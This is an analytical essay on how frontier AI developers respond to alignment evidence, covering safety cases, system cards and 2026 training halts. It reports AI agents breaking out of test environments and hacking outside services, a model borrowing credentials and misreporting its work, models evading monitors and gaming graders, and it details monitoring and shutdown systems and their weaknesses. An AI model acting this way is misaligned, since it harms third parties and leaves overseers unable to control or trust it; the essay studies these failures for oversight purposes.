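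### Safety cases as an alternative

A company could also require its staff to make a safety case before work continues. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

An alignment finding has a more definite role in a safety case than under a capability threshold. If the case claims that a model does not deceive its supervisors, evidence of deception contradicts part of the argument, and the staff who want to continue have to repair the argument.

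OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the fairly demanding procedure that the guidelines set out. The safety case covers the model's alignment training, the sealed environment that contains it and the monitoring of its behaviour. A different member of staff then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.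 Each of them can veto the training run.

Most importantly, the guidelines would let the head of safety stop a training run alone, even over evidence unrelated to a capability threshold, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery threatened to invalidate the safety case.

It was less clear how far OpenAI had adopted this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers "should" have a veto, and OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice. All the reviewers work for Altman, so a veto might not hold in a serious dispute with him. A veto would still force him to overrule a named colleague, which is harder than quietly disregarding advice.

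By November, OpenAI had extended part of the idea from reinforcement learning to later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before release. However, OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and it did not name an alignment result that would make a model fail.

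Some outside work gives an idea of the claims that such a case might contain. In November, OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, to investigate whether its models could secretly work against it. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
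- demanding tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- people or monitoring systems could detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI described this kind of assessment as complementing its safety cases. The assessment's claims are useful because evidence can contradict them. For example, one confirmed attempt at subversion by a model in internal use would disprove the claim that there had been none. OpenAI could require work to stop whenever one of these claims is disproved, but it has not published such a rule.

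### How a system card reaches a verdict

Without a rule, developers rely on an overall judgment. They publish much of it in system cards, documents that accompany new models and report their test results.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. It released the newer model despite the higher risk rating. This did not breach its policy, which does not define either rating or attach any consequence to moving from one to the other.

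Such a change is also hard to interpret. The newer model might have behaved worse, or it might have behaved equally well but been more capable of doing damage. The testers might also have become less confident in their tests. These explanations call for different responses, and readers can't tell from the rating alone which of them apply.

Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. If a system card follows the same approach, a model could do badly on a test of honesty and still get a low risk rating because the company watches it closely. That is a reasonable way to estimate danger, but a low rating does not mean that the model is trustworthy.

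Anthropic's policy does not set out a separate approval for system cards, though a new model's rating presumably reaches the Responsible Scaling Officer before release. The policy does not specify what result would make the risk too high, and the officer could in principle accept any result if the safeguards were strong enough.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can respond when evidence about a model's alignment gets weaker. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The problem was serious enough for staff to look for its root cause. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention this work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed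 them.

A drop in monitorability makes every reassuring result weaker evidence of alignment, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to discover that it has recognised a test or is hiding something. The drop does not prove misalignment. If OpenAI had already required proof that it could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, the drop might have delayed Astra's release. Under the Preparedness Framework, it was one more factor in deciding whether the safeguards were adequate, a decision for Altman or someone he designated.

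David Robinson led the writing of Astra's system card and resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the card is "screaming that things are horribly wrong". If he is right, a developer can publish alarming evidence about a model and still release the model under its own rules.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing bad news. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports from the previous six months. If every report led to an automatic halt, staff might be slower to write them, and outsiders would learn less. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra without a rule requiring it to. But without such a rule, it remains free to release the next model on similar evidence.

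### Twelve runs out of 400

An invented example shows how much each company's rules would require. Auditors give a coding agent 400 staged tasks, each with a shortcut the agent has no permission to take, such as using an engineer's password. In 12 runs, the agent takes the shortcut and leaves this out of its report. The company's engineers already use the agent, its public release is three weeks away, and a successor is going through reinforcement learning.

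The observed rate is 12/400, or 3%. The auditors can allow for chance with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.03, *n* is 400 and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. This gives (0.0348 ± 0.0174)/1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. The interval accounts only for random variation from sampling tasks like these. If the agent recognised some of the tests and behaved better because of it, the real rate could be well above 5.2%.

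None of the three frameworks requires the company to take the agent away from its engineers. Anthropic might have to publish the finding in a Risk Report or a separate analysis. It would also have to promptly investigate any staff report of a suspected breach of its policy, but a model hiding its actions is not in itself a breach. Anthropic would be free to pause the agent or leave it running.

At OpenAI, the same behaviour could get a faster response if it happened live. If an Astra model agent used a stolen password to cross a critical security boundary, the monitors should raise an alarm, and staff would have 30 minutes to rule it out or pause the activity. An audit report of 12 such cases is not an alarm, so it would go through the ordinary review of whether the safeguards were still sufficient. The published rules therefore allow one suspicious event to stop an agent within the hour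 while a careful study of 400 runs waits for a meeting, which would be odd.

Google DeepMind's response would depend, as in Lena's case, on whether the agent's use had needed approval in the first place.

The rules are stricter about release. If the agent had "High" capability, OpenAI would have to argue that its safeguards work even on a model that sometimes conceals its actions, though Altman would decide whether the argument succeeded. Google DeepMind could not release a model that had reached one of the thresholds until the unnamed "governance function" had accepted the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could withhold approval, but no rule would require them to.

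All three could also approve the release without ignoring the audit. If monitoring catches 90% of the concealed actions, the agent would get away with one in 0.3% of tasks like these, or about 0.5% at the top of the interval. If only one real task in 100 offers a similar shortcut, there would be roughly 3 to 5 undetected cases per 100,000 tasks. An executive could honestly call this a low risk and still be badly wrong, because the calculation assumes that the agent is no better at hiding from the monitors when the stakes are higher.

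OpenAI's September guidelines would have the most effect on the successor's training. If the successor's safety case relied on the earlier agent's good behaviour, the audit would undermine that case, and the company should then use its plan to pause the affected runs. IT之家 reports that staff should also be able to trace whatever a misaligned model has contributed to later work, such as training data it generated or answers it graded. That would matter here because an agent that hides its own shortcuts might reward a successor for taking them.

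Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, does not require anyone to sign off on the misalignment risk of further training. Anthropic's framework would matter only if one of its commitments to delay already applied. The 12 runs could then prolong the delay by making it harder to argue that catastrophic risk was contained.

Suppose the company retrains the agent, repeats the audit and finds no concealment in 400 runs. The Wilson interval is now 0% to about 1%, which is an improvement on the staged tasks. The agent may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have learned to recognise the audit. OpenAI's guidelines address a related danger by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent. None of the three frameworks specifies how many clean runs or what other evidence the company would need before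 trusting the agent again.

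## Has OpenAI halted work over alignment evidence?

OpenAI has halted work over alignment evidence at least once. In September 2026 it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Its other halts that year followed either an unauthorised action by a model or a finding that a model might have dangerous abilities.

| Halt in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
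|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Incidents during internal use | Internal deployment | Not published, probably weeks | New tests, retraining and closer monitoring |
| Latest models meant for release, disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment |
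| Astra, from 7 August | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Internal work that fell short of new security requirements | Varied by task | Meeting the requirements |
| Most capable models, September | Incident during training | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days, until 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Alignment test results | Release | Still unreleased in early November | None published |

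OpenAI's announcements attribute these decisions to "we" or to the company. They do not name the person or committee that made them.

### The long-running model

The first case involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model went beyond its permissions, once to publish results that staff had asked it to share only internally and once to look for other systems' private answers. Existing tests had not predicted this behavior, so OpenAI paused access to the model.

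OpenAI did not publish the dates of the pause. It disclosed the problem about two months after announcing the mathematical result, and by then some staff had had the model back for several weeks. If the pause came after the announcement, it probably lasted no more than about five weeks.

Before restoring access, staff turned the failures into new tests. They also found that the company's models were forgetting instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews each session as a whole, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. It can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

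Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. "Low severity" is a fair description of the outcome but a generous one of what the model attempted, which is the part that bears on alignment.

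OpenAI presented the episode as support for "iterative deployment", its practice of giving a model to some users and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, criticised this approach when he resigned. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

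The limited trial found faults that the tests had missed, and OpenAI stopped. But the results had already been published outside the company. Staff quickly withdrew the posting, but other people had already seen the method and were using it in their own work. This did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small language model, but the company's next mistake might not be harmless.

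### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. The incident led to several halts of different sizes.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each job separately. Unlike at Lena's company, each job stayed off by default until someone had cleared it as safe to resume.

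The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The Reuters report *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, published in The Straits Times, described a pause in "much of its model development", while Fortune described a pause in some aspects of training, with other research and product work continuing. OpenAI's own description is closer to Fortune's. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, so outsiders could not monitor whether the company kept to it.

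OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI announced in August that it was using smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". No other training halt in 2026 came as close to depending on alignment evidence. The announcement's wording also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, since a lack of evidence was enough to keep the run on hold.

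But OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. Its explanation on 1 September was mostly that it had set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment and that the new requirements were in place. The same post included good alignment results for Astra itself but did not present them as the reason for the restart. It also mentioned strengthened alignment "thresholds", so OpenAI may well have had in mind an alignment result that would have kept the run on hold, but it did not publish one.

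The breach was evidence of misalignment, since nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. It was also much harder to ignore than a test result, because a break-in has a victim who may go to the press or the police, and an executive does not need a researcher to explain why it matters. We can therefore infer little from OpenAI's reaction to the breach about how it would have treated a warning from its own testers in June.

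### Astra and the cyber threshold

OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August for a different reason. Early tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

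This is the only halt of the year that the framework plainly called for, because of its rule for Critical models. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it had confirmed that the rule applied, when it could have spent weeks arguing about whether "cannot rule out" was the same as "has reached".

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however. Some training and testing continued because it already met the stricter security requirements. As of 18 August, staff still had to move a significant number of other tasks to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. This seems a sensible way to halt work on a model with dangerous abilities, because researchers need to run the model to make it safer.

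On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported in August that the company still intended to release Astra eventually, so the evidence affected the release date and the safeguards more than the decision to release.

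Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke publicly for the decision and briefed reporters on the safeguards. OpenAI did not state in its announcement what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended or who made the final decision.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models.

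The delay was a poor result for the 30-minute rule OpenAI had adopted in August. If the 20 September alarm concerned a critical security boundary, the run continued for about two hours too long.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had barred the research systems from the internet and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found several, which staff closed before training resumed.

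OpenAI concluded that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that take some effort, and these models can apply a lot of effort.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Nobody outside the company had confirmed that the condition was met. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

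By OpenAI's account, the repairs were nearly all to the model's environment: software patches, tighter network restrictions, better monitoring and faster shutdown. These are worthwhile, and they are quicker than finding out why a model tried to get out. But they mean that OpenAI resumed work because it trusted its containment more, not because it had new reasons to trust the model. A misaligned model that is later deployed internally, with access to the company's code and messages, will be much less confined.

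One of the improvements addresses the two and a half hours. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identification number, which the computers running the model check before they produce any output. Once Control Room marks the job as terminated, they stop producing output. An automated monitor can trigger the stop, so nobody has to be awake. If Control Room fails, every research job stops.

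OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Together, these measures change the default for research quite a lot, because a job now needs permission to start and can lose that permission in seconds. They do not help if staff see the warning and decide it is not serious enough to act on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of OpenAI treating alignment evidence as decisive. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Jain gave the reasons.

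Jain told reporters in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user. Scope and authorisation concern what an agent may do during a task. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It also misled users more often than the previous version about what it had and had not done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises the original Wall Street Journal report.

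These faults are worse in combination. If an agent oversteps but reports it honestly, the user can undo the damage and forbid it next time. But if the agent gives a false account, the user may never find out, and anyone who judges its reliability from its own reports will think it safer than it is.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. For example, an agent updating a customer database might find that its password has expired. A lazy agent would give up, an overly persistent one would borrow an engineer's password and finish the job, and a good one would ask how to proceed. Training that mainly rewards finished jobs will tend to discourage giving up, but may also encourage borrowing passwords. The persistent agent would get full marks on a test that only checks the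 database.

This case differs from the earlier ones in several ways. OpenAI reported no break-in by this model, and Mint notes that a different model reached the internet on 20 September. The published rules did not require a halt, and the leadership could have decided that monitoring made up for the lower scores. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks, and OpenAI could have shown it off at its annual developer conference the next day. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update over the model's behaviour, but only after releasing it.

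The decision is limited evidence, though, because OpenAI had other reasons not to release the model. It had disclosed the September incident three days earlier, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump in Washington. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have looked terrible. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since a model that misreports its work is a bad product, especially for businesses that want it to work on their files unsupervised. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers loved and that deceived only its testers.

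It is also unknown how far the model fell short. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, which suggests that the company has a standard in mind, but the public statements did not specify the bar or give the model's scores. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

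### Who decided, and what became of the model

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SAG, Altman or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decided to hold the model back. Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Altman may have designated Jain to decide or approved a recommendation from the SAG.

The SSC could also have stopped the release on its own authority, but no public account suggests that it had to use that authority. Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, and this timing is the only evidence that he influenced the outcome.

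If Altman wanted to release the model and the committee refused, OpenAI has a working check on its chief executive. If Altman and Jain agreed from the start, the check is untested, and the next decision depends on whether they agree again. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That describes the company's practice accurately enough, but it doesn't specify who has to be convinced that a slowdown is needed.

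Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the result, but that people need a way to determine how companies reach these decisions. Barez's objection is more basic than Jackson's, because whether or not a company should have this power, outsiders can't judge how well it uses it without knowing who took part in the decision.

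OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity reports that the September pause in training did not affect the model, and that OpenAI expected to use its base for further reinforcement learning and new models in the GPT-6 series. The company also planned to investigate the root causes of the model's behaviour.

Whether OpenAI can safely reuse the base model depends on what caused the misbehavior. If reinforcement learning taught the model to overstep and mislead, retraining the same base better could produce a well-behaved successor. If the tendency was already in the base, successors might inherit it, perhaps in a form that the old tests no longer detect. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it announced its plans, so it presumably did not yet know which was true. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying fault,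 and that OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement extended beyond those tests.

News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while Mint wrote that the company had scrapped its plans for an October release. Six weeks later, the model had not appeared. By 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The names suggest that the models are related, but the list does not show whether Sol or Terra shares a base with the withheld model.

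### The model that OpenAI did release

A few weeks before withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The SSC could have stopped the release but did not. It may have approved the release explicitly or just not objected, and OpenAI's announcement of 1 September does not mention a vote. Christiano had not yet joined.

The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra rested on its very good behaviour in tests. Staff built "honeypots", staged tasks that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, from the hardest problems in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests when staff switched off its usual safeguards. Astra never did, and it didn't try to get around an automated reviewer that had refused one of its actions. OpenAI called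 Astra its most aligned model to date.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out the tension between these results and the loss of monitorability. If GPT-6 Astra had recognised every honeypot as a test, it would have scored just as well, and staff would have had less chance of noticing why. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but it became harder to rule out.

Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. This suggests that the label "most aligned" depended on which tests OpenAI chose. OpenAI's results could still be right, because a model may respect limits in one set of tests and ignore them in another.

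In October, while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, OpenAI agreed with them that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In September, however, it had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over a worse score but had not stopped GPT-6 Astra, even though that model's scores were harder to check. That is an awkward precedent, because a company that wants good scores and tolerates unreadable reasoning could end up with models that are very good at passing tests, whether or not they are aligned.

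The honeypot results also raise the question of whether OpenAI should have withdrawn Sol, which was already available to customers. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had tested Sol without safeguards and that, in its view, the production safeguards in place in July would have prevented the breach. Still, 56% is a startling figure for a model in public use, and OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 among its recent models in November. OpenAI might never have released a new model with that score, but withdrawing Sol would have taken it away from people who were using it.

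## Have Anthropic, Google or Meta halted work over alignment evidence?

Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after discovering that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. There is no public record of it withholding a finished model over poor alignment test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Google and Meta both held models back in 2026, but there is no documented case of either company halting work over alignment evidence.

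Anthropic's best-known delay, announced on 30 November 2026, is harder to classify. The company said that one aim was better alignment but that no particular finding had prompted the delay.

### The delay of November 2026

In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He also said the company was holding back general release of new advanced models.

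Anthropic delayed pretraining "primarily in order to give us time" to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has the model. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

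Small-scale research continued during the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was reviewing its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers make the delay more credible, because waiting six weeks without making changes would leave the same faults in the training run.

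Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the hold on releases to a different cause, safeguards that were too weak to prevent misuse by users. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally as well as commercially, so Anthropic's own staff seem to have waited for some models too.

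News reports attribute these decisions to Amodei or to the company and do not describe a vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's new measures include risk assessments, signed off by the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. If Anthropic treats that signature as a condition for starting, the RSO could hold up the January run by not signing. That power would be clearer than any the RSO has under the written policy, which doesn't define which development decisions need approval. But Amodei described the new measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and until it does, it can drop them without amending its policy.

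### How a precaution differs from a finding

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor when staff tested it. Anthropic delayed a model that did not exist yet, so there were no results for anyone to treat as decisive.

The difference matters most when the company has to decide whether to resume. Suppose auditors found the current Claude hiding unauthorised actions in 3% of staged tasks, and Anthropic postponed its next training run until the rate fell below 0.5%. Outsiders might think 0.5% too high, but they would know what the company was waiting for, and a rate of 2% in January would mean a longer wait. Anthropic's actual condition is that it must be satisfied with its progress. Two honest executives could disagree about whether the same improvements were enough, and the one with more power would decide.

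Researchers who find worrying evidence also can't cite a precautionary delay as a precedent. Lena, the invented tester, couldn't argue that the 31 log edits she found in 1,000 runs were as serious as whatever caused the November delay, because Anthropic didn't attribute the delay to a specific result.

A company still has good reasons to take precautions before it has evidence. Rare misconduct can take tens of thousands of test runs to detect, so a company that stops only when it has a finding will sometimes stop too late. Delaying a training run is also easier than interrupting one, and nobody can steal a model the company has not trained. Anthropic's decision may well have been wiser than waiting for evidence, but it gives little indication of how the company would respond to an unwelcome test result on a model it badly wanted to release.

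Anthropic made the decision knowing that incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less serious, had happened at the company. Amodei had admitted this in September. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he blamed the incidents partly on a failure to filter out broken training environments, which reward a model for the wrong thing. For example, if the program that marks a coding exercise only checks whether the word "passed" appears in the output, a model can get full marks by printing "passed", and after enough such rewards it may learn that cheating works.

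Anthropic addressed this cause directly by reviewing its environments during the delay. The earlier incidents therefore probably helped convince the leadership that alignment needed more work, even if none of them triggered the delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find this out in time, or to stop once he has. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but not that it would find out about a problem in time, since the company acted without having found one.

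### Was the delay real, and was it costly?

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

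Before November began, Anthropic described the delay to investors in its prospectus as a choice. That would be odd if the company had simply run late, as one critic quoted by Freedom Bunker alleged. The critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the failure as moral restraint.

However, in the prospectus, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, and it added improving alignment as a second reason a month later. It may have found more uses for the time, or it may have given investors only the reason that seemed most relevant to them. Either way, alignment evidence was probably not the main cause of the delay.

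How much six weeks matters is also disputed. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may also matter more than it used to, since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

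Anthropic also kept releasing products during the autumn. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, even though it rated the misalignment risk higher than for Opus 5. It then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research division, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

The delay still went further than Anthropic had promised. In September, the only step it committed to taking alone was to admit outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. By the end of November, the company had postponed its next model without an agreement from any rival.

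### Fourteen days

Anthropic announced another restriction on the same day, which applies whether or not anyone finds a problem. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build the next one. During that time, staff can use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

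This changes the default for part of internal deployment. Lena's agent kept working during the ten days it took to get a decision. If it had been a new frontier model at Anthropic, and she had tested it as soon as training finished, the 14-day wait would have kept it out of that research for all ten days. But the engineers might still have used it for ordinary programming, and 14 days is a short time to study a model that may recognise tests.

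Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research and has not announced that anyone will check which jobs use the model. The criticism is fair, because an experiment such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably could improve both safety and capability. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants legislation to require a longer wait.

### The pauses of summer 2026

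Anthropic came closest to halting work over alignment evidence in July and August. It stopped external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It explained both steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed the system's settings.

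It is debatable whether this was misalignment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and that in one case a third-party test environment was misconfigured. Testers might, for instance, tell a model to break into a fictional company but accidentally give it the address of a real one. If the model never realises the mistake, the fault is the testers' because it did what they asked, but if it notices that the customers are real and carries on, the fault is at least partly in the model.

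Anthropic first told Congress, in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz adds that the company later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why one then collected credentials there. In September, Amodei said that broken training environments were partly to blame, which also implies that something had gone wrong in how the models learned to behave.

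The letter shows a weakness in leaving this judgment to the developer. If Anthropic classifies an incident as a configuration error, it can fix the configuration and continue, but if it classifies the incident as misalignment, it has to check whether other models trained in the same way have the same fault. A finding of misalignment is much more burdensome, and the people who would bear that burden decide how to classify the incident.

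Anthropic's actions were more cautious than its letter. It paused the training environments, which would make little sense if the only fault was in a test, so someone evidently thought training might be part of the problem. Accounts of the pauses do not identify that person or the people who allowed the environments back into use.

Anthropic also strengthened its controls. A new system monitors each model while it works. If the model seems to be trying to break out of a test or exploit its flaws, the system stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026). The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Like OpenAI's repairs after its September incident, these changes make it harder for a model to do damage but don't make the model more trustworthy.

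Starting in April, around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and their old teams paused developing new features. Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before its members could go back. These criteria are more definite than being satisfied with progress, but they determined when employees could return to their usual jobs, not when a model was fit for use. The transfers began three months before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, so they cannot have been a response to that discovery.

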